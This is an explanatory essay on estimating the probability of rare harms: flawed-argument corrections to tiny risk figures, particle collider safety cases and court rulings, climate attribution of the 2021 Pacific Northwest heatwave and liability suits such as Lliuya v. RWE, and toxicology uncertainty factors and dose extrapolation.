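In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader gives the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

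The chance of a flaw in the report may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

The correction matters less when the reported probability is higher, but it can still be large. Suppose Rasmussen's model had a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the true core-melt rate in that case was one in 1,000. The overall estimate would rise from one in 20,000 to about one in 7,000.

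Ord and colleagues help readers judge P(*A*) by splitting an argument into its theory (the general science), its model (which applies the theory to the case at hand) and its calculations (which produce the number). If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for each of these being good enough for the purpose, then P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*), assuming that calculation errors are unrelated to the other two. With invented figures of 99.9 percent for the theory and 99 percent for each of the others, the argument has about a 2 percent chance of failing.

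The paper gives historical examples of each kind of failure:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates additional heat.
- **Model.** In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
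- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

One objection that Ord and colleagues address is that a flaw in the calculation could just as easily mean the danger is smaller than reported. They agree that this is generally true, but when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the extra risk can never be removed. They answer that a second, independent argument can shrink this risk to an acceptable size, since both arguments would have to fail.

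A third objection is that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. The reply is that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. Finally, the argument might itself be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that readers should accept the one-in-a-billion estimate, the remaining 10 percent chance that the right estimate is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

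The formula is a theorem, so a critic has to dispute the numbers put into it, and P(*X*|not *A*) is the weakest of them. If the reader in the example thought that a flaw would leave only a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the total would be two in a billion, hardly different from the reported figure. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. A bad proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall, and engineers would have to estimate that likelihood from what else they know about bridges. The formula shows that a reported probability of one in a billion cannot settle the question alone, but it does not supply a replacement.

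### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at nearly the speed of light. People have feared that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth. A third possibility is that empty space is not in its most stable state, and a collision could start a bubble of more stable space that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path.

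The oldest reply, which physicists made in 1983, is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, particles that arrive from space at high speed, constantly collide with the Earth, the Moon and the stars. KIT, a German research university, calculates that over several billion years they have caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million programs like that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built near Geneva.

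The comparison is incomplete because two beams that meet head-on in a collider could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies off at high speed and may pass through the Earth without doing anything.

In 1999, before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists addressed this gap for strangelets. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where slow strangelets could also form. Stars would eventually absorb these strangelets while forming, and would explode if the strangelets were dangerous. From the number of exploding stars that astronomers see, the physicists concluded that the risk was less than two in a billion per year of operation.

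Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one. They also cite a 2004 paper by the physicist Adrian Kent, who found mistakes in the probabilities given in different versions of the argument.

In 2005, after the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a more basic flaw in its safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for disasters that leave no observers. They avoided this problem by using the Earth's formation date. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. Correcting the flaw revealed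 no danger, but experts had missed it in an argument on which the collider's approval partly depended.

CERN's first safety report on the LHC, in 2003, considered strangelets, black holes and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole) and found no threat. Physicists generally assumed that a microscopic black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. But nobody had observed this, and in 2001 two physicists had proposed using colliders to test the prediction. Critics asked how scientists could rely for safety on a theory they still hoped to test.

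In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. Several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth's survival would show that they are harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs too. White dwarfs are burned-out stars so dense that they would trap even fast-moving black holes made by cosmic rays. Astronomers have observed white dwarfs far older than they could be if such fast-growing black holes existed.

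This evidence is better than the Earth's own survival because people can observe whether other stars have been destroyed. It would not help with the expanding bubble of space, because a bubble travelling at the speed of light would reach people at the same moment they could first see it.

CERN's 2008 safety review concluded that there was no basis for concern. Ord and colleagues praised its use of several arguments but wanted more analysis before the LHC started. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC's discoveries, the chance that the safety case was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, and Ord and colleagues thought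 nobody had justified a figure that low.

The arithmetic of the two pumps applies here too. If each of the three arguments about black holes had a one in 100 chance of failing, and they failed independently, all three would fail once in a million. Even if their failure meant a 10 percent chance of disaster, the expected deaths would be 650, which is within the limit. But if one mistaken idea about gravity undermined two of the arguments together, the chance of all three failing could be one in 10,000, raising the expected deaths to 65,000. The evidence from white dwarfs is valuable mainly because it still holds if Hawking was wrong about evaporation, although it depends on other physics, including how black holes absorb matter.

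### What courts did with the collider suits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal district court in Hawaii to stop the LHC, relying on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because American involvement was too small to qualify. The U.S. government had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote on CERN's council. The court therefore had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the collider was safe. Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed but wrote that Congress had not passed the law to let them hold their debate in federal court.

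The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), upheld the dismissal because Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. He needed to show a credible threat of harm, and the judges held that he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". They added that the U.S. government did not control the LHC, so its failure to write an environmental report could not cause the Earth's destruction, and a ruling against it would not stop the experiments. CERN was not a party because the plaintiffs had never properly served it. The judges did not say how probable a harm must be for the threat to count as credible.

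A German woman who had lost in lower courts took her case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it sufficiently (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" and noted that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

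Of the three decisions, the German one came closest to the scientific question. Its demand for a coherent account resembles Ord and colleagues' answer about the pencil, since a feared outcome without a mechanism gives no reason to choose one action over another. But a physicist could meet that demand by describing a mechanism, without showing that the disaster was at all likely.

Another German court relied directly on the safety reports. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a state justice ministry's account that, given CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports, a hazard was impossible "according to the state of science". In the formula, this means P(*X*|*A*) is zero. The probability of disaster is also zero only if the state of science is certain to be right. A court may reasonably assume this to reach a decision, but it has not shown it.

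### Judging the assessors

The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), analyzed the dispute as though a court had to decide it on the merits. A judge cannot check the physics, and every potential expert has a personal stake, either a career in science or a fear of the black hole. Johnson proposed that judges instead examine the people and institutions behind a safety assessment, looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and outside influence.

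The Reactor Safety Study is a useful test of this proposal because decades of later evidence are available. A judge in 1976 would have found several warning signs. The study had begun at an agency that promoted nuclear power, its statistics were poor, its staff had brushed aside valid criticism, and its summary was more reassuring than the analysis justified. Lewis and colleagues, who had the necessary expertise and spent a year on the work, found much the same problems but could not tell whether the risk was higher or lower than reported. The results of the 1990 study suggested that plants were, if anything, safer than reported. The judge would therefore have been right to distrust the figure, but wrong to treat the warning signs as proof of danger.

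Castle Bravo tests the proposal in the other direction. The designers were among the best in the world, the underlying theory was well established, and they had strong reasons to get the answer right. An outsider would probably have found little to object to, yet the designers' prediction was wrong by a factor of nearly two or more.

Johnson's four questions help a judge estimate P(not *A*), the chance that the assessment is flawed. They do not help with P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of the harm if the assessment is flawed, for which the judge still needs evidence about how the harm would occur. If working in particle physics counted as a disqualifying bias, no collider could pass, because nearly everyone who understands a collider works in that field. Judges would also have to ask the same questions about the plaintiffs' experts, who may have weaker theories and have faced less review.

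The proposal works best where a judge can check what the assessors did. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that assessors test a model's predictions against smaller and more common accidents, and that one team argue for danger while another tries to assess the risk objectively. A judge with no training in physics can find out whether any of this happened, who chose the team arguing for danger, and whether the assessors answered its objections.

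## How climate attribution puts a probability on unprecedented weather

In event attribution, climate scientists simulate the whole climate many times and count how often a given heatwave appears. They do this for the world as it is and for a world without human emissions, and the main product is a comparison between the two. They use simulations because a heatwave has no parts like the pumps and valves whose failure rates nuclear engineers use to calculate the probability of a meltdown.

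### Two climates and one ratio

Scientists first define the event by choosing a quantity to measure, an area, a length of time and a threshold. They then estimate *p*₁, the probability that the weather reaches the threshold in a given year of today's climate, and *p*₀, the same probability in a climate without human emissions. From these they calculate

probability ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

attributable fraction = 1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁

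Suppose a city has just had its first summer with an average temperature of 25 °C. A climate model produces 10,000 summers under today's conditions, and 100 of them are at least that hot. In another 10,000 summers without human emissions, 25 are. The probability of such a summer is then 1 percent with emissions (*p*₁) and 0.25 percent without them (*p*₀), so the ratio is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75 percent. If 400 cities faced the same odds, about four would have such a summer this year, and about one would have had it without the emissions, though nobody could identify which one.

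The ratio is often more reliable than either probability. If the model makes hot summers twice as common as they really are in both climates, *p*₁ and *p*₀ both double and the ratio is still 4. The shared error cancels out, as it does in the NRC's comparisons of reactor designs. But a planner still needs an accurate *p*₁ to know how often such summers will come.

Counting also requires simulations long enough to contain the event. In a study of a 2021 heatwave, one model simulated 3,823 years without human influence. If a heatwave never appeared in that many years, the rule of three would exclude only annual probabilities above about 1 in 1,270. For rarer events, scientists use extreme value theory to fit a curve to the temperatures of each year's hottest day and read the probability from it.

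### The European summer of 2003

The field developed from an estimate by Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They looked at average summer temperatures over a large part of continental Europe and chose a threshold that only 2003 had exceeded since records began in 1851. They were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer.

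The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a higher central estimate, a ratio of 4 (range 2 to 10), which means an attributable fraction of 75 percent (range 50 to 90 percent). "At least doubled" is easier to defend than "quadrupled" because it holds as long as the true ratio is above 2. It is also more useful in court, since some judges treat a doubled risk as showing that a cause was more likely than not responsible.

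The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel of climate experts, wrote that outside influences such as human emissions could not be blamed for an individual extreme event, but might have changed its probability.

### Hotter than the fitted limit

In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke local records by several degrees. The village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C, the highest temperature ever recorded in Canada, and a wildfire spread there the next day. The heat caused an estimated 619 excess deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

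*Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) defined the event as the hottest day of the year, averaged over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. On that measure, 2021 reached 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

Researchers first fitted an extreme value distribution to the years up to 2020 and let it shift upward with global temperature. The curve matched those years very well, but it implied that the region's temperature could not exceed about 35.5 °C (± 1.3 °C) in the climate of 2021. Anyone who had used it to plan for the summer of 2021 would have put the probability of a 39.7 °C day at zero.

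The ceiling depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail, which short records cannot determine precisely. In this family of curves, a ceiling exists only if the shape parameter *ξ* is negative. It lies at *μ* + *σ*/|*ξ*|, where *μ* is close to the temperature of a typical year's hottest day and *σ* measures the spread between years. With *σ* at 1.7 °C, the ceiling is 4.25 °C above *μ* if *ξ* is −0.4 and 8.5 °C above if *ξ* is −0.2. Even with the 2021 observation included, the 95 percent interval for *ξ* ran from −0.5 to 0, and at 0 there is no ceiling.

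Philip and colleagues tried three ways of treating the new observation:

| Treatment of 2021 in the fit | Estimated frequency of such a day in the 2021 climate |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | Never |
| Leave out its value, but reject any curve with a ceiling below 39.7 °C | At most once in 10,000 years |
| Include it | About once in 1,000 years, and at most once in 100 |

The researchers found none of the three fits fully satisfactory. They normally leave out the event under study, because including it when the region was chosen for its record heat makes such heat look more common than it is. Here they had drawn the region's boundaries by population and terrain, which partly removed that objection, and they chose the third fit, which includes the event.

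The team then found the temperature that each climate model reached once in 1,000 years, rather than using 39.7 °C for all of them, because some models simulate hotter temperatures than others. These temperatures ranged from 30 °C to 43 °C. For each model, the team calculated how many times rarer its temperature would have been when the world was 1.2 °C cooler. The best estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.9 to infinity. Combining models and observations, the team concluded that climate change had made the heatwave at least 150 times more likely and about 2 °C hotter. If *p*₁ is one in 1,000, then *p*₀ is at most one in 150,000 and the attributable fraction is at least 99.3 percent.

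The observations alone gave a ratio of 390, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to infinity, so the figure of 150 depends on the models. Even without the models, the interval's lower bound of 3.2 implies an attributable fraction of 69 percent. The evidence that emissions made the heatwave much more likely is therefore far stronger than the evidence about how likely it was.

The paper offers two explanations for the size of the record. One is bad luck. The affected area covered about 1.5 percent of the world's land, so such a heatwave could occur in any of some 60 areas of that size. If each area has one every 1,000 years, one will occur somewhere in the world about every 15 years.

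The other explanation is that something amplified the heat, such as dry soil, which cools the air less because it has little water to evaporate. If so, the heatwave belongs to a different population from earlier ones, and a curve fitted to those does not apply to it. Philip and colleagues assumed the first explanation and called for research on the second.

Later work gives some support to the first. In *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022) used long simulations and a different branch of statistics. They found that the event was unlikely but possible within the climate's ordinary variability, and that climate change had greatly increased its probability. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) notes that earlier heatwaves involved similar conditions, but that several of these conditions were exceptionally strong in 2021, including record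 temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere.

### Disputes over the event and the models

The choice of event is a version of the reference class problem. Philip and colleagues also analyzed single weather stations, and estimated that the 2021 temperature would occur once in 300 years in Seattle, once in 700 in Portland and once in 1,000 near Vancouver. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) defined the same heatwave by its average temperature over five days in the American states that reported a disaster. Its central estimate was that climate change had made the heatwave 3.1 °C hotter and more than 10,000 times as likely, with a lower bound of 7 times as likely.

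Both definitions are reasonable, and they lead to the same conclusion about the direction and rough size of the effect. But an advocate could quote "at least seven times", "at least 150 times" or "more than 10,000 times" for what the public would regard as one event. A court or regulator can guard against this by asking when and why the scientists chose the definition. Quilcaille and colleagues applied one rule to every event, taking the dates and places from a disaster database, which makes it harder to choose a definition that gives a favorable answer.

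Philip and colleagues accepted a climate model only if it reproduced the region's seasonal cycle, its pattern of hot and cool places, and the spread and shape of the distribution of its yearly maximum temperatures. Twenty-one models passed. The shape matters most for a record-breaking event because it determines the upper limit on temperature, but the shape test excluded no models. Its acceptable range was so wide that every model's best estimate fell inside it. The models that failed did so because their temperatures varied too much or too little between years. The tests therefore show that the accepted models handle ordinary hot summers well, but they are weaker evidence about how the models handle a day 5.7 °C above the record.

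The models might also all share a fault, which agreement among them would not reveal. The paper notes that models do not adequately represent the rapid increase in European heatwaves. To allow for a shared fault, the team also calculated a more cautious result by giving the observations as much weight as all the models combined.

### Storylines

Some scientists avoid the two probabilities. In the storyline approach, they take the weather pattern as given and ask how much worse warming made its effects. For the 2021 heatwave, they would start with the area of high pressure that settled over the region and estimate how many degrees hotter warming made the heatwave.

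The storyline approach can suit a legal dispute better than a probability ratio. Suppose a power station fails at 39 °C, and a heatwave reaches 39.7 °C, with warming contributing 2 °C. The station would have kept running without the warming, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether the heatwave was a one in 1,000 or a one in 10,000 event. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, suggest that storylines could help reconcile scientists' and lawyers' ideas of cause.

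However, a storyline does not show whether warming made the weather pattern itself more or less common. It also does not estimate how often the event will recur, which insurers and flood planners need to know. For a harm that has not yet happened, a storyline can describe a plausible disaster but cannot give its probability.

### Tracing heat and losses to companies

An injured person sues a particular company. Two 2025 papers in *Nature* extended attribution from humanity's emissions as a whole to individual fossil fuel producers.

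Callahan and Mankin studied 111 producers. They first ran a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then ran it again without one company's, counting emissions from both producing and burning the fuel it sold. The difference between the runs was that company's contribution to global temperature, about 0.025 °C in 2020 for Chevron. They then used 80 simulations from larger models to convert this into changes in the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they used the observed relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

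Extreme heat due to the 111 producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. Estimates for single events are less certain. For Russia's 2010 heatwave, Chevron's estimated effect ranged from an economic gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion. The global totals are the most certain of these estimates, but any one plaintiff suffered only part of the global loss.

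The results also depend on the year the count starts, which can't be chosen on scientific grounds. A producer of 5 percent of emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. The paper leaves the choice of year to lawyers, judges and juries, along with whether to set the benefits of fossil fuels against the damage.

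Damage often depends on how intense an event is, so Callahan and Mankin did not simply multiply losses by the attributable fraction. For example, emissions account for more than 99 percent of the probability of the 2021 heatwave, but that does not make them responsible for 99 percent of the deaths. Without those emissions, an equally rare heatwave would have been about 2 °C cooler and might still have killed many people.

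Quilcaille and colleagues estimated how much climate change had raised the probability of heatwaves from 2000 to 2023. They took 226 heatwaves from the disaster database EM-DAT and kept the 213 that passed checks on the data and statistics. Climate change had made all 213 more likely. The median increase was about 20-fold for heatwaves in 2000–2009 and about 200-fold for those in 2010–2019, and 55 of the heatwaves had become at least 10,000 times more likely. The 180 producers in the study accounted for about half of the increase in intensity. Only nine of the original 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, which reflects poor reporting more than a lack of heatwaves there.

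Emissions from the largest producer studied, the former Soviet Union, made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and emissions from the smallest, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, did so for 16. These multiples are easy to misread because they compare a producer's contribution with a pre-industrial probability close to zero. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance before industrialization and has a one in 100 chance now. A company whose emissions added one in 100,000 to the probability contributed 10,000 times the original probability but only 0.1 percent of today's.

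Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the 213 heatwaves studied only 0.04 °C hotter on average. Scientific American notes that many estimates for individual companies remain highly uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

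Multnomah County in Oregon, which includes Portland, has already made such a claim, suing major oil companies for $50 billion over the 2021 heatwave, according to Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors*. According to the same article, people in North Carolina who lost property to Hurricane Helene could not readily use Callahan and Mankin's framework, which covers only heat.

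### Lliuya v. RWE

In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, sued the German energy company RWE in a German court over a flood that had not yet happened. He owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. A flood from the lake destroyed much of the city in 1941. Lliuya argued that warming had enlarged the lake and that ice or rock falling into it could send another flood to his house. He estimated that RWE had produced 0.47 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and he wanted the company to pay the same percentage of the cost of protective works, or about €17,000.

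A court in Essen dismissed Lliuya's claim in 2016, but the Higher Regional Court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence, and judges and experts traveled to Huaraz in 2022. Lliuya first had to show that a flood seriously threatened his house. If he did, the court would then examine whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger.

He lost on the first question. In its judgment of 28 May 2025, the court accepted its experts' estimate of about a 1 percent chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years, or roughly one in 3,000 per year. It considered this risk too low. It also found that any water reaching the house would be too shallow and slow to endanger the building.

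Lliuya's side objected that the estimate left out future warming, which could thaw the frozen ground that helps stabilize the slopes above the lake. Lliuya's side also relied on general statistics about ice and rock falls in mountain regions. The court preferred its experts' analysis of this lake, its slopes and the path to this house, because general statistics could not show how likely these slopes were to fail.

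That is a reasonable answer to the reference class problem, since the broad class included many mountains unlike this one. It does not fully answer the objection about warming, because a site analysis describes the slopes as they are now, and the 2021 heatwave showed how badly a good fit to past conditions can mislead. But even if warming tripled the probability, it would be only 3 percent over 30 years, so the objection would have changed the result only if warming's effect was very large or the court was willing to act on a small risk.

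The simple model of the two errors would favor protection at 1 percent if the flood would cost at least 99 times as much as the works to prevent it. The court instead asked whether harm to Lliuya's own property was sufficiently likely. Event attribution could not have helped him pass that test, because even an attributable fraction of 100 percent would have shown only that emissions caused all of a 1 percent risk.

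The court nevertheless accepted the principle behind his claim. German property law can make a large emitter responsible for a threat to someone's property, even on the other side of the world and when many others also emitted. If the threat is serious enough, the emitter may have to help prevent the damage. If it refuses, a court can hold it liable, before any damage occurs, for a share of the costs proportional to its share of emissions.

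### The chapter removed from the judges' manual

In the United States, the dispute has extended to what judges may read about attribution in their reference manual. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, publishes the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition appeared on December 31, 2025. ProPublica reports that it had 1,682 pages, more than 90 of them on climate science, including methods for attributing weather events to warming.

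Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the center on January 29 to withdraw the climate chapter. Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges* (2026) reports that they called the chapter "advocacy-based" and objected that the lawyer Jessica Wentz and the climate scientist Radley Horton, who wrote it, both belonged to a climate law center at Columbia University. They also said the two had apparently consulted nobody who disagreed with their idea of the consensus. On February 6 the center's director replied that the chapter had been removed. Twenty-one attorneys general then urged the National Academies to remove it too, in a letter that the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) published.

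Wentz and Horton published a defense and rejected the charge that they had applauded litigation as a political tool. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that an oversight committee of judges and scientists had reviewed the draft and a separate group of judges and scientists had reviewed it anonymously. *Political attack* reports that more than two dozen contributors to the manual protested that the removal deprived judges of "a carefully reviewed baseline explanation of the relevant science". The academies kept the chapter on their website.

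The National Academies reversed course on August 7 and took down the climate science chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that House Republicans had asked the administration in May to investigate whether to cut off the academies' federal funding, and that in July President Trump ordered officials to examine that funding. The academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2026) states that questions about how they had developed the chapter warranted an independent review, and that the review is "not about the validity of climate science". A spokesperson said it should finish by the fall.

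*"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) alleges that more than 40 percent of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme event attribution came from a 2020 law review article, word for word or lightly reworded. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, directs the Columbia center and also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. Pielke first made the accusation in March, months before the academies took the chapter down, and repeated it in October, after Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee released a report on their own investigation.

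If the allegation is true, a judge would have good reason to want a different author for a neutral guide. This would be the kind of outside influence that Johnson, in the collider dispute, wanted judges to look for. It would not change the estimates for 2003 or 2021. Other scientists made those estimates and published them with their methods, and a court can examine them without the manual.

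## How regulators judge new chemicals without human evidence

There is no evidence yet of how a new chemical affects people, and scientists may not deliberately make volunteers ill to find out. Toxicologists test it on rats and mice instead, usually at doses far above anything people would encounter, because a test on a few hundred animals can detect only common effects. Regulators must then use the results to judge the danger to people at much lower doses. One standard method sets a dose that people's exposure should stay below, and another estimates the probability of harm.

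### Dividing a no-effect dose

Suppose toxicologists give groups of rats 0, 10, 50 or 250 milligrams (mg) of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day. Rats on 50 mg develop liver damage and rats on 10 mg do not, so 10 mg is the no-effect dose. The regulator divides it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 in case some people are much more sensitive than average. The result is 0.1 mg per kilogram per day, or 7 mg a day for a 70-kilogram person.

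Toxicologists call these divisors uncertainty factors. Unlike the liver damage, which is measured, each factor of ten is a policy choice. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954. That factor is probably large enough for most chemicals, but not for all. Thalidomide, for example, caused severe birth defects in people at doses that have little effect on rats or mice.

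Regulators add further factors when they have less evidence. In 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed GenX, which DuPont had introduced to replace PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. From animal tests, EPA calculated a starting dose for people of 0.01 mg per kilogram per day and divided it by 3,000. That number is the product of four factors: 10 for differences among people, 3 for remaining differences between animals and people, 10 because the main study was short, and 10 because some kinds of test were missing. A manufacturer that wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for new tests, which could shrink the last two factors.

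A no-effect dose may still harm some animals. If none of 50 rats show damage, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent by the rule of three, and with only ten rats it could be 26 percent by the exact calculation that the rule approximates. A small test can therefore miss an effect that a larger one would detect, and so give a higher "safe" dose. Many assessors now prefer a benchmark dose for this reason. They fit a curve to the results from all the groups and take a cautious estimate of the dose that would affect, for example, 10 percent of the animals.

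Neither version gives the probability of harm at the final limit. Someone who takes in 0.1 mg per kilogram a day may face a small risk or none. A regulator can use such a limit if the statute calls for a margin of safety, but an insurer could not calculate a premium from it.

### A straight line to low doses

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, American regulators usually assume that no dose is entirely safe. They draw a straight line from the extra cancer rate at a high dose down to zero. For example, if 10 mg per kilogram a day caused tumors in an extra 10 percent of rats, the regulator would estimate a risk of one in 100,000 at 0.001 mg per kilogram, or ten extra cancers among a million people who took in that much every day for life. In practice, assessors adjust for body size and start from a cautious estimate of the high-dose result, so their figure is closer to an upper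 limit than to a best guess.

The tumors at 10 mg are a measurement, but the line is an assumption. Other shapes fit the same result:

| Assumed shape | Extra risk at 10 mg | At 5 mg | At 0.001 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero | 10% | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk rises with the square of the dose | 10% | 2.5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| No effect below 1 mg, then a straight line | 10% | 4.4% | None |

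In a group of 50 rats on 5 mg, all three shapes predict between one and three extra tumors, so an ordinary experiment cannot distinguish between them. At the dose people would receive, the predictions from the first two shapes differ by a factor of 10,000.

Testing the low dose directly would take too many animals. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 rats without a tumor, and more in practice because some rats develop tumors without exposure. In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to find the dose that caused tumors in 1 percent of them. In the same mice, liver tumors increased roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumors stayed rare at low doses and then rose steeply. Even with that many mice, the experiment could measure only risks about 1,000 times higher than one in 100,000.

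The biological argument for the straight line is that a single mutation can help start a cancer, and that if a chemical adds to a process that already causes some cancers, a small extra dose should cause a proportionate number more. The argument against it is that cells repair some damage to their DNA, and that very high doses can kill tissue and cause tumors as it regrows. Tumors in animals may also be a poor guide to the risk in people. Saccharin caused bladder tumors in male rats through a reaction in their urine that does not occur in people, and the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. When nobody knows how a chemical causes tumors, American regulators generally use the line anyway, because they would rather overstate the risk than understate it.

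The European Food Safety Authority divides a cautious estimate of the dose that causes tumors in 10 percent of animals by the dose people receive, rather than using the line to estimate a probability. It generally regards a ratio of 10,000 or more as being of low concern. In the example above, the ratio is exactly 10,000. American and European assessors could therefore reach similar decisions from the same rat data, but only the Americans would have to justify a probability.

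### Inference from similar chemicals

Sometimes a chemical has not been tested on animals either. Assessors then look for tested chemicals with a similar structure, check whether the body absorbs and breaks down both in similar ways, and assume that the new one is about as toxic. This method, called read-across, is important in the United States because a company can notify EPA of a new chemical without having tested its toxicity.

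The older chemical's toxicity has been measured, but assessors must judge whether its differences from the newer chemical matter, which raises the reference class problem again. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but people drink ethanol, while a small amount of methanol can blind them. Read-across is more convincing when assessors can explain why the older and newer chemicals should act alike and have confirmed it with at least a few tests on the newer one.

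### Lead in gasoline

In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Refiners and additive makers sued, arguing that EPA had to prove actual harm.

Both sides accepted that lead is poisonous at high concentrations and that about 90 percent of the lead in the air came from cars. They disagreed about whether airborne lead added much to what people absorbed from food and old paint. No single study answered this, so EPA combined a theoretical calculation, studies of city residents and of people who worked near traffic, and two laboratory experiments that accounted for the volunteers' diet. The volunteers absorbed close to the amounts of lead that the calculation had predicted.

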